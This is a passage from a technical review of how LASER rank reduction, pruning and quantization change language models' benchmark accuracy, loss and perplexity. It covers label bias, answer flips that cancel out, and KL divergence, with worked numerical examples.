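This test would be useful for FEVER, where GPT-J's accuracy was close to 50% before its LASER edit. If the two labels were equally common, a model that can't tell true claims from false ones would score about 50%, and so would a model that ranks the claims well but almost always gives the same label. The original model's area under the curve would distinguish the two cases.

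Such biases are common. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that 20 models tended to prefer particular option letters, and traced this partly to a preference for the letter tokens themselves. With four lettered options, no single threshold separates the answers, so the more natural check is to shuffle the options and see whether the model keeps choosing the same content or the same letter.

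### Edits that remove bias

Two studies removed such preferences by changing a model's internal parts. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for components in the feed-forward and attention blocks that favoured one label almost regardless of the input, and switched them off. They chose the cut-offs that best balanced the labels' average logits, whereas LASER searches for the highest accuracy.

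Removing the bias still raised Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on 12 datasets from 67.1% to 70.5%. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 94.5%. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it rose only from 50.0%, the score a model would get by always giving the same label, to 53.7%. Removing the bias can't help much if the model ranks the examples poorly.

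Zhou and colleagues also improved GPT-J, so two of LASER's three models contain removable label biases. The feed-forward components they switched off are rows of the output matrix, and the input matrix controls how strongly each row contributes. LASER's edits to input matrices could therefore weaken the same biases. But in *UniBias*, switching off the feed-forward components alone raised Llama 2's average by only 1.3 points, while switching off the attention components as well raised it by 3.4 points.

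Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, used actual pruning. They shuffled the options to find the direction in the hidden state most associated with wrong answers, then zeroed the 32 rows of the final output matrix that interacted with it most, about 0.002% of the model's weights. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge and a measure of how far the model's distribution of answer letters was from the correct one, where 0 is a perfect match.

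| Model | Accuracy | Letter imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% → 56.7% | 0.494 → 0.302 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% → 67.2% | 0.040 → 0.040 |

Llama was strongly biased toward some letters and gained 4.4 points, while Mistral had little bias to remove and gained nothing. Adding an "I don't know" option to Llama's prompt, and ignoring it when choosing the answer, raised accuracy further, to 60.7%, without changing the weights. A gain of several points after pruning is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning unless the researchers have checked for letter bias.

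Choi and colleagues' scoring method also shows how easily competition between wordings can enter a test. The letter A has two tokens, one with a space before it and one without, and they add the two tokens' logits. This multiplies the probabilities, but the chance of either token is their sum. If A's tokens have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.001 and B's have 0.05 each, A is three times as likely as B in total, but adding the logits would select B.

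### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

The wrong options also help explain why a model's loss is easier to predict than its accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues studied this in June 2024 (revised in 2025), using five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a score followed training compute across the models in a family.

On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the answer options reduced that share to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but switching to accuracy weakened the correlation again. The measures ranked in the same order in at least 82% of comparisons across benchmarks, model families and statistics.

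They attribute this to fluctuations in the probabilities of the wrong options as models grow. In the earlier example, a probability of 0.40 for the correct option gave a right or a wrong answer depending on how the rest was split among the other options. These fluctuations don't average out, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct option.

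Many forecasts of accuracy are nevertheless based on the loss. *Signal and Noise* (2025), for example, first predicts a large model's loss on a task and then converts that loss into accuracy. This works only if models with the same loss have similar accuracy. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the losses on individual tokens and a model's earlier accuracies instead of the average loss. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve that predicts accuracy from loss.

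Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts of the loss separately in *DataDecide* (2025). They trained 1,050 models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 collections of text, then used small models to predict which collection in each pair would give the more accurate large model. At small scales, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the options each predicted at least as well as any other measure on most tasks. Accuracy, option-normalised probability and the correct answer's margin over the best wrong option tended to predict better nearer the target size.

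The total probability of the options contains no information about which one is correct. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how much relevant text a model was trained on. A model's loss on correct answers can therefore fall as the subject or format becomes more familiar, even if the model gets no better at choosing between the options. The same could happen when engineers compress a model using sample text that resembles the benchmark, and only the option-normalised loss would show whether the model had become better at choosing.

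## Loss on ordinary text and accuracy on benchmark questions

Papers on compression report two losses. One is the NLL of the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. The other is the NLL per token of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, usually reported as perplexity. An edit to a model can lower the first and raise the second. For example, LASER lowered GPT-J's loss on CounterFact answers but raised its perplexity on the Pile.

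The two losses reward different predictions. Let $q(w)$ be the share of ordinary texts in which word $w$ follows a certain phrase, and let $p(w)$ be the model's probability for it. Let $a$ be the only answer that a benchmark accepts after the same phrase. Then

$$\text{text loss} = -\sum_w q(w)\ln p(w), \qquad \text{benchmark loss} = -\ln p(a)$$

The text loss is lowest when $p$ equals $q$, but the benchmark loss is lowest when $p(a)$ is 1. If 10% of texts continue "Madrid is located in" with "Spain", a perfect model of ordinary text gives "Spain" a probability of 0.10, so its benchmark loss is 2.30 nats. Any edit that raises this probability also raises the model's text loss at that point. An edit to an imperfect model may lower both losses.

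### Suppressing a generic word

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, June 2024, revised 2025) proposes a mechanism for this trade-off. They applied LASER to Pythia-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and kept 1.25% of the rank of the input matrix in the last feed-forward layer. The table gives the probabilities of possible next words after "Madrid is located in", and how much the edit changes the loss if each word comes next.

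| Next word | Original | Edited | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 | +2.9 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 | −1.3 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 | +3.5 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 | −0.6 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 | −0.8 |
| All other words | 0.309 | 0.581 | Varies |

The edit lowers the loss from 2.54 to 1.20 nats on a benchmark that accepts only "Spain", but raises it from 0.70 to 3.61 nats on text that continues with "the". If these were the only two possible next words, the edit would lower the average text loss only if "Spain" followed more than 69% of the time. But the original model gave "the" six times as much probability as "Spain".

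Suppressing generic words accounts for only part of the gain. If the edit had lowered the probabilities of "the" and "a" without changing the relative probabilities of all other words, "Spain" would have risen to 0.178. It rose to 0.300 because its share of the probability on those other words also grew, from 18% to 31%. The suppression contributes 0.81 nats of the 1.33-nat gain, and the larger share contributes 0.52.

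Whether accuracy improves depends on the scoring rule. The original model continues the prompt with "the north of Spain", and the edited model continues it with "Spain". Accuracy rises if only the first word is scored. If "Spain" can appear anywhere in the text, both answers are marked correct, although Madrid is not in the north. The original model also predicts "Spain" if the prompt ends with "in the country of", so it already contained the fact.

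Chen, Bruna and Bietti found the same effect on 20 other prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", in three Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They also tested sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Across 100 of these sentences, a partly trained Pythia-1B gave the right name 2.3 times as much probability as "the" before the edit and 12.3 times after it.

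This mechanism can explain LASER's gains on CounterFact, but not the six results in which accuracy rose and the benchmark loss got worse. Lowering the logit of a single generic word makes every other word more probable. If the edit had only suppressed "a" after "The person is", GPT-J's loss on "male" and "female" would have fallen, but it rose by 0.34 nats.

### A task with a generic answer half the time

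To find out where a model stores such habits, Chen, Bruna and Bietti built an artificial task. Each sequence of characters contains a fixed trigger character several times. The token after each trigger is, with equal probability, either the right answer for that sequence or a generic token that is the same in every sequence. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict what follows. The right answer changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to look it up in the earlier text, but it can predict the generic token just by recognising the trigger.

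A small two-layer transformer trained on this task learned to give the generic token a probability of about 0.5, as the training data warranted. Removing the second feed-forward layer raised the probability of the right answer to about 0.98. The second attention layer had learned to look up the tokens that followed earlier triggers and skip any that were the generic token. The feed-forward layer had learned to add the generic token whenever it received the trigger.

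This edit has opposite effects on the two losses:

| | Original | Second feed-forward layer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the generic token | 0.50 | At most 0.02 |
| Loss on clean answers | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Loss on text like the training data | 0.69 | At least 1.97 |

Clean answers are test cases in which the right answer always follows the trigger. In text like the training data, the generic token follows half the time and now has a loss of at least 3.91 nats, so the average loss is at least 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 3.91, or 1.97 nats. This raises the perplexity at that position from 2.0 to at least 7.1. No edit could have lowered the original average of 0.69 nats, because the model had already learned the right odds and 0.69 nats is the entropy of a fair coin toss.

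Removing the first feed-forward layer instead made the model predict the generic token with high probability, so the benefit depends on which layer is removed. Where the tendency to predict the generic token is located also depends on the architecture. When the second feed-forward layer was a single linear map, removing either layer helped, and removing the first helped more.

The feed-forward layer stores the habit of predicting the generic token after the trigger because it can learn this habit faster than the attention layer can. Chen, Bruna and Bietti prove this for the first training step of a simplified model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. The feed-forward layer receives the trigger itself, which is the same in every example, so a few examples are enough to link the trigger to the generic token. The attention layer starts by averaging over the whole sequence.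 Its signal for the generic token is weaker by a factor of about the vocabulary size, so it needs correspondingly more examples to distinguish that signal from noise.

Pythia-1B learned in the same order. It predicted "the" in the Mary and John sentences after about 10 training steps, but didn't start to solve them until after about 2,000.

### Why removing small singular values can help

Deleting a layer is cruder than reducing the rank of a matrix. Chen, Bruna and Bietti prove a theorem about rank reduction in a single matrix that maps two input words to three outputs: an answer for each word and a generic token. In the training data, the generic token replaces the right answer with probability $\alpha$. After long enough training, the full matrix predicts the generic token with probability $\alpha$. If we keep only the largest singular value, the probability of the right answer approaches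 1, because the direction with the smaller singular value is responsible for predicting the generic token.

The proof works because the matrix is always a sum of the same two patterns. The first raises the logit of each word's own answer relative to that of the other word's answer. The second is identical for both words and raises the logit of the generic token relative to those of both answers. Training strengthens both patterns, but the first has the larger singular value. The next table shows what each pattern adds to the logits in an example with $\alpha = 0.3$, where the singular values are 6.0 and 2.5.

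| | Right answer | Other word's answer | Generic token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits from the larger component | 3.00 | −3.00 | 0 |
| Logits from the smaller component | −0.72 | −0.72 | 1.44 |
| Total | 2.28 | −3.72 | 1.44 |
| Probability with both components | 0.70 | 0.002 | 0.30 |
| Probability with the larger one only | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

Dropping the smaller component lowers the loss on clean answers from 0.36 to 0.05 nats but raises the loss on text like the training data from 0.61 to 0.95 nats.

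The theorem relies on strong assumptions: the word vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, the matrix starts at zero, training proceeds in infinitely small steps, and $\alpha$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4. In experiments, smaller values of $\alpha$ gave the same result. With many input words, the habit still occupies one direction, but $\alpha$ determines whether that direction has the smallest singular value. If it doesn't, removing the smallest singular values discards something other than the habit.

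The theorem also concerns an attention matrix in a model without feed-forward layers, while LASER's published gains come from feed-forward matrices. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti trained a transformer without feed-forward layers, keeping 5% of the rank of one attention matrix improved its predictions only slightly, and keeping 1% ruined them. The theorem shows that small singular values can encode a generic tendency, but it doesn't show that they usually do in large language models.

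### Ranking compressed models by perplexity

Engineers often use perplexity to choose between compressed versions of a model. To test this practice, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, removed seven or nine layers from each of three 8-billion-parameter models. They selected the layers with seven search algorithms, guided either by perplexity on web text or by a likelihood margin on commonsense questions. For each model and number of layers removed, they compared the ranking of the seven results by perplexity with their ranking by average accuracy on six benchmarks.

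The agreement depended on what had guided the search. When it was the margin on questions, versions with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate, with a median rank correlation of +0.55 over the six settings. When it was perplexity, the median was −0.27, and five of the six correlations were negative. (A positive value here means that lower perplexity goes with higher accuracy.)

The strongest reversal was a correlation of −0.78, for Llama 3 8B with seven layers removed by perplexity. The version with the highest perplexity (22.6) had the best accuracy (58.2%), and the version with the lowest perplexity (19.4) had the worst (55.5%). But two pairs of algorithms produced identical scores throughout, so the seven results represent only five distinct outcomes.

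The reversal also depends on a single benchmark, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions. The version with the best average scored 62.3% on BoolQ, about what a model would get by always answering yes, and the others scored between 43% and 59%. Excluding BoolQ changes the correlation from −0.78 to +0.19.

BoolQ also accounts for the largest accuracy gap between the two ways of guiding the search. With nine layers removed from Qwen3 8B by one of the algorithms, the results were as follows:

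| Search guided by | Average perplexity on three texts | Accuracy on six benchmarks | BoolQ | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 27.6 | 54.4% | 44.9% | 56.2% |
| Margin on questions | 966.6 | 60.1% | 85.6% | 55.0% |

The model with 35 times the perplexity has the higher average accuracy, although it is slightly worse on five of the benchmarks. The questions that guided its search came from the training sets of several commonsense benchmarks, which may have given it an advantage. Still, it kept most of its accuracy on multiple-choice questions despite a perplexity of nearly 1,000, which would normally indicate a broken model.

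Kim and colleagues used one random seed and describe the correlations as general trends, not statistically rigorous results. Their data suggest that small differences in perplexity predict accuracy poorly among versions already selected for low perplexity.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* compares compression methods, rather than layer choices, on financial tasks. It reports the following results for Llama 3.1 8B, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text. The classification scores are averages over five tasks of F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The numerical scores are average accuracies on four question-answering tasks.

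| Version | Perplexity | Classification | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant (8-bit) | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Simple rounding (4-bit) | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT (half the weights removed) | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda (half the weights removed) | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

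The six methods rank in the same order by perplexity as by classification accuracy. On numerical questions, GPTQ ranks second by perplexity but fourth by accuracy. It has a lower perplexity than AWQ but does worse on all four numerical tasks, by 8.9 points on the hardest. The two rankings for numerical questions are still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and perplexity clearly separates the quantized models from the pruned ones.

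The choice of text may have favored GPTQ in the perplexity test. All the methods that needed sample text used Wikipedia articles, and the test used held-out text from the same collection. GPTQ adjusts its rounding to preserve each layer's output on the sample, whereas AWQ uses the sample only to set scaling factors, so GPTQ may preserve performance on Wikipedia text particularly well. Measuring perplexity on a different collection would test this.

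The two groups of tasks also differ in format. For classification, the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed labels, but for the numerical tasks, the model had to write an answer of up to 2,048 tokens. A model can fail to finish such an answer even if it predicts each next word of a Wikipedia article fairly well. The most damaged pruned model reached the token limit on about 45% of questions, often because it repeated itself without giving an answer.

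### Equal perplexity penalties with unequal damage

Perplexity can also miss the loss of specific knowledge. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested quantized models of the kind people download to run on their own computers. They asked each model to define 429 rare English words and, separately, to use each word in a few sentences. At about 2.6 bits per weight, two models had nearly the same increase in perplexity on Wikipedia text:

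| Model | Perplexity | Increase in NLL per token | Correct definitions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.71 → 11.16 (+44.7%) | 0.37 nats | 3.6% |
| Granite 4.0-H 1B | 11.80 → 17.42 (+47.6%) | 0.39 nats | 43.6% |

The number of lost definitions differs twelvefold. After quantization, Granite included the requested word in 89% of its responses, down from 91%, but the test did not check whether it used the word correctly. In one case, the quantized version treated "dirge" as a possible misspelling of "dire" and wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

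Rare words hardly affect perplexity because they make up so little of a text. A typical word in this test occurs about once in 4.6 million words of English. If the loss on that word rose by 10 nats, the average loss would rise by about two millionths of a nat per word, and 429 such words together would add only about a thousandth of a nat. Nearly all of the 0.39 nats must therefore come from more common words.

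Across nine series of quantized files, however, the increase in perplexity and the share of lost definitions had a rank correlation of 0.96. This is compatible with the twelvefold difference because a rank correlation depends only on order, not on the size of the differences. Granite had the slightly larger increase in perplexity and lost more definitions, so the pair counts as correctly ordered. A user can therefore use perplexity to judge which of two models is probably more damaged, but not to estimate how many definitions either has lost.

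Absolute perplexity gives no safe threshold either. Qwen2.5 3B at 3 bits has a perplexity of 15.4 and defines 47% of the words correctly, while the unquantized Qwen2.5 0.5B has a perplexity of 15.3 and defines 68% correctly. Both models tokenize text the same way, so their perplexities are comparable.

Perplexity clearly shows when a model has stopped working. The lowest-precision version of Qwen2.5 3B had a perplexity of 21,797, up from 9.04, and wrote only digits and fragments of mixed scripts. The working models that Singh and colleagues measured at that precision all had perplexities between 11 and 46.

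### The relation across different models

The best evidence that text loss is a guide to ability comes from comparing different models, not compressed versions of one model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. "Compression" in the title means compressing text, not models. A language model can be used to store text in fewer bits, and the number of bits needed is its NLL in different units.

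They measured bits per character, since the models split text into tokens differently:

$$\text{bits per character} = \frac{\text{NLL per token}}{\ln 2} \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of characters}}$$

A perplexity of 10 on tokens that average four characters corresponds to 0.83 bits per character. In each of the three areas, the relation between bits per character and the average benchmark score was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95.

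Huang and colleagues matched the text to the skill, using web pages for knowledge, Python code for coding and mathematics papers for mathematics. All of the text was recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. They also limited the main comparison to models that had completed only their initial training, reasoning that further training on instructions makes a model less suited to predicting arbitrary text. Compression studies often take neither precaution. For example, the financial study and the study of rare words both used Wikipedia text to evaluate models trained to follow instructions.

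Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found no clear correlation between loss and accuracy when they tested newer coding models in the original setting. Part of the problem was formatting. The scorer could extract no code from 136 of StarCoder2 3B's answers. After brief training on 4,995 correctly formatted examples, that number fell to one.

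With this training and a wider range of programming languages and tasks, Xuyang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. This relationship is a curve on which equal reductions in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor. They suggest that the earlier straight line was part of this curve.

### Why the relation can fail for edits of one model

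Larger models trained on more text usually predict text better and recall more facts, so the same cause improves both loss and accuracy. Compression has no such common cause, because removing a layer or truncating a matrix can damage the prediction of common words, the recall of facts and the ability to finish an answer by different amounts.

The range of the comparison matters too. Suppose that text loss predicts benchmark scores with a typical error of 5 points. Among models whose predicted scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation between predicted and actual scores is

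$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{15^2 + 5^2}} = 0.95$$

When the predicted scores of edited versions of one model have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same 5-point error gives a correlation between predicted and actual scores of $2/\sqrt{2^2+5^2}$, or 0.37. With seven edited models, a correlation this weak can easily be negative by chance.

This fits the results for layer removal. When perplexity guided the search in Llama 3 8B with seven layers removed, the seven versions had perplexities between 19.4 and 22.6, which predicted accuracy poorly. When the margin on questions guided the search in Qwen3 8B with nine layers removed, perplexities ranged from 61 to more than 54,000, and the most accurate version had the lowest perplexity.

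Training minimises the loss on ordinary text, so a trained model is already near a low point and most changes to its weights raise that loss. An edit has more room to improve a benchmark's answers, because training does not directly minimise the loss on them. LASER raised GPT-J's perplexity but nearly doubled its accuracy on CounterFact, whereas we would expect slightly worse answers from the relation across models.

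## Answers that change while the averages hold still

Compression can change many of a model's answers while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that selects one option from a fixed list, on 31,275 questions from 12 public benchmarks. A 4-bit version answered 1,000 of them differently from the original. Of those answers, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 went from wrong to right, and 134 went from one wrong answer to another. The 4-bit version therefore got six fewer questions right, a drop in accuracy of 0.02 percentage points.

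The 4-bit model's probabilities got worse, with the Brier score rising from 0.2344 to 0.2372. The score stayed at 0.2344 when the unquantized model ran in the same software. Calibration error fell slightly, so the higher Brier score suggests that the 4-bit model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than before.

### How gains and losses cancel

Let $g$ be the share of questions that go from wrong to right and $l$ the share that go from right to wrong. Then

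$$\text{change in accuracy} = g - l, \qquad \text{flip rate} = g + l$$

For the 4-bit version of Clef, $g$ is 1.37% and $l$ is 1.39%. The flip rate is 2.77%, but accuracy barely changes because $g$ and $l$ nearly cancel.

Changes on individual questions can also cancel out in the average NLL, which stays the same if the correct answer's probability doubles on one question and halves on another. Changes in accuracy cancel out under different conditions, so either average can stay the same while the other changes. The table gives the probability of the correct option on two invented questions with two options each.

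| What stays fixed | Original | Compressed | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.81, 0.25 | 0% → 50% | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.55 | 50% → 50% | 0.71 → 0.90 |
| Both | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60 | 50% → 50% | 0.71 → 0.71 |

In the last row, both answers change and neither average registers it.

### Flips in quantized models

Dutta and colleagues published the first large study of this effect in July 2024. They compared six quantization schemes on seven tasks, mainly using chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They defined a flip as an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changes from one wrong answer to another didn't count, though including them would have raised the multiple-choice figures by 20–40%.

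Accuracy mostly stayed within 1% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights kept flips to 1.4% or less throughout. Harder tasks had more flips. On GSM8K's arithmetic word problems, 12% to more than 30% of answers flipped. The gains and losses in the next table are calculated from the reported flips and accuracies. Bitsandbytes is a widely used quantization library.

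| Model and scheme | Task | Flips | Gained | Lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat, SmoothQuant 8-bit | MMLU | 13.6% | 5.6% | 8.0% | −2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, bitsandbytes 4-bit | PIQA (everyday physics) | 6.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 70B chat, bitsandbytes 4-bit | GSM8K | 18.3% | 9.6% | 8.7% | +0.9 |
| Command R+, bitsandbytes 8-bit | GSM8K | 12.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 0.0 |
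| Command R+, bitsandbytes 4-bit | GSM8K | 31.7% | 6.2% | 25.5% | −19.3 |

The 8-bit version of Command R+ is a better example of cancellation than the cases with the largest flip rates. One in eight of its answers flipped, but its accuracy was identical to three decimal places. The 31.7% flip rate for another version of the same model mostly reflects plain damage, which shows clearly as lower accuracy.

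Some flips are not caused by compression. On a subset of 2,400 questions, Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted the server, switched software or processed the questions in different batches, without changing how the weights were stored. Between 0% and 0.92% of answers changed. Quantizing to 4 bits changed 3.5–5.8% of answers, but one 8-bit format changed only about 1%, close to the 0.92% seen when the stored weights stayed the same.

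### Why wrong answers change more often

Flips should lower accuracy. On a four-option question, a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes has only one right option among the three it can move to. Most models also answer more questions correctly than incorrectly, so more of their answers can change from right to wrong.

Dutta and colleagues explain the near-balance by the margin, here the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. A small shift in the probabilities can reverse a small margin but not a large one, and models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong. The table gives average margins on MMLU and the share of answers that changed under 4-bit bitsandbytes quantization.

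| Chat model | Margin when right | Margin when wrong | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.715 | 0.493 | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.758 | 0.434 | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi 6B | 0.720 | 0.363 | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi 34B | 0.824 | 0.469 | 6.0% | 19.4% |

The original Llama 2 70B answered 63.2% of the questions correctly and 36.8% incorrectly. Compression changed 5.0% of the correct answers to incorrect ones, a loss of 3.2% of all questions. It also changed 13.2% of the incorrect answers, or 4.9% of all questions. Half of these changes produced the correct answer, a gain of 2.4%, so accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. If compression had changed incorrect answers at the same 5.0% rate as correct ones, and a third of those changes had produced the correct answer, the gain would have been 0.6% and accuracy would have fallen by 2.6 points.

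Half is more than the third expected by chance, presumably because the right option is often the model's second choice. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives its first choice a probability of 0.40 and its second 0.36. Switching to the second lowers the chance of being right by only 0.04. If the model switched this way on 8% of questions, about 6% of all answers would change from right to wrong or wrong to right, but accuracy would fall by about 0.3 percentage points.

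That argument assumes the changes are unrelated to which option is right. The assumption fails when compression destroys specific knowledge or makes a model unable to finish its answers. Far more answers then change from right to wrong than from wrong to right, as happened with Command R+ at 4 bits.

Later studies confirm that answers change mostly where the original model's first choice led by a small margin. The original Clef gave its first choice a probability below 0.7 on 17.7% of the questions, and 89% of the 4-bit version's changed answers were on these questions. The answer changed on only four of the 19,233 questions where the original gave its first choice a probability of at least 0.9.

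*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) describes the pattern with a simple formula. If quantization adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a margin $m$, then

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a flip is 31% when the margin is half of $\sigma$, 16% when it equals $\sigma$ and 2.3% when it is twice $\sigma$. The formula closely fitted six 4-bit reward models, which score answers instead of writing them, over 6,765 comparisons each. In two reward models trained by a different recipe, about 96–98% of flips had margins smaller than $2\sigma$.

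### KL divergence and total variation

A flip count misses every change that leaves the top answer in place. Two other measures compare the whole list of probabilities. With $p_i$ for the original model's probability of token $i$ and $q_i$ for the compressed model's,

$$\text{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \text{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Total variation and KL divergence are both zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others, so it can't exceed 1. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it is large when the compressed model gives very little probability to a token that the original gave a high probability.

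For example, if compression changes three tokens' probabilities from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20, the total variation is 0.12, the KL divergence is 0.036 nats, and the top token changes. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) proves that changing the top token requires a total variation of at least half the original margin between the top two tokens, here 0.10. The first token's loss and the second's gain must together close that margin, and neither can exceed the total variation.

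Researchers usually average both measures over many tokens. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found that average KL divergence and the flip rate had a rank correlation of 0.98 across models and quantization schemes.

### Does symmetric noise leave perplexity unchanged?

Dutta and colleagues argue that perplexity hides changes just as accuracy does. They plotted how quantization changed the log-probability that Llama 2 13B gave to each token of a Wikipedia text, and the changes looked roughly symmetric around zero. Symmetric noise of any size, they conclude, leaves perplexity unchanged. To illustrate this, they added random noise to the log-probabilities of the chat version:

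| Standard deviation of the noise | Perplexity | KL divergence | Tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 0 | 61.3% |
| 1 | 5.70 | 0.20 | 58.2% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 1.86 | 42.5% |
| 5 | 5.70 | 5.67 | 21.5% |

The claim holds for noise added directly to log-probabilities, because NLL is an average of log-probabilities and zero-mean noise averages out. But the noisy values are no longer probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct word and one other word 0.5 each. Adding 1 to the correct word's log-probability turns 0.5 into 1.36, which is too large to be a probability, and subtracting 1 turns it into 0.18. The average NLL over the two cases is still 0.69 nats.

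Compression changes the logits before softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to one. If the correct word starts with a probability of 0.5 and its logit rises or falls by 1 with equal chance, its probability becomes 0.73 or 0.27. The NLL is then 0.31 or 1.31 nats, and the average of 0.81 is 0.12 higher than the NLL without this noise.

The general case works the same way. Let $h_i$ be the change in the logit of token $i$, and let $c$ be the correct token. The new NLL is

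$$-\ln q_c = -\ln p_c - h_c + \ln\sum_i p_i e^{h_i}$$

If the noise has a mean of zero and is unrelated to which token is correct, $-h_c$ averages to zero. The last term, which comes from the rescaling, does not. For small changes it is approximately

$$\ln\sum_i p_i e^{h_i} \approx \sum_i p_i h_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}_p(h), \qquad \text{Var}_p(h) = \sum_i p_i h_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big)^2$$

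The first part also averages to zero, so the expected rise in NLL is about half the variance of the noise, with each token weighted by the model's probability for it. In the two-word example, the variance is 0.25, which gives an estimated rise of 0.125, close to the actual 0.12.

An exact version holds for noise of any size. *DV-Lens* (2026) proves that

$$\text{change in NLL} = \sum_i p_i h_i - h_c + \text{KL}(p\|q)$$

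When the noise has zero mean and is unrelated to the correct token, NLL rises on average by exactly the expected KL divergence, because everything else averages to zero. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) showed something similar for a family of simpler models. Random noise in the inputs adds a penalty to the expected loss, and this penalty is always positive and doesn't depend on the correct labels.

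If the noise in Dutta and colleagues' experiment had acted on the logits, perplexity would have risen from 5.70 to about 7.0, 37 and 1,650, assuming the KL figures are averages over the same text. Perplexity instead stayed at 5.70, which suggests that they calculated it without rescaling the noisy probabilities. They say it is unclear whether such noise accurately represents compression.

Their plot can still look symmetric, because small noise mostly cancels. If tokens occur about as often as the model predicts, the average NLL rises by half the variance of the token-by-token changes, so perplexity understates small changes far more than large ones. Changes with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats raise the average by only 0.02 nats, which is hard to see in a plot and would raise a perplexity of 4.57 to 4.66. Changes with a standard deviation of 1 nat raise it by about 0.5 nats, which increases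 perplexity by about 65%.

For NLL to stay fixed despite a KL divergence of 0.05 nats, the compression has to favour the correct tokens by enough to offset those 0.05 nats. Ordinary text leaves little room for that, because training has already made most of the available gains. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024) relates the resulting rise in perplexity to weight errors. As *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) restates the theorem, each layer adds an amount proportional to its relative squared weight error if the errors are small. The approximation can fail at very low precision.

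### From distance to changed tokens

Almeida Felicio measured how many of a model's choices change at a given distance, using 802 altered copies of 19 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations included several kinds of quantization and pruning, layer removal, and random noise in the weights. In most tests, the original model generated a text by greedy decoding, and then the original and the altered copy each predicted every token of that text from the same preceding words.

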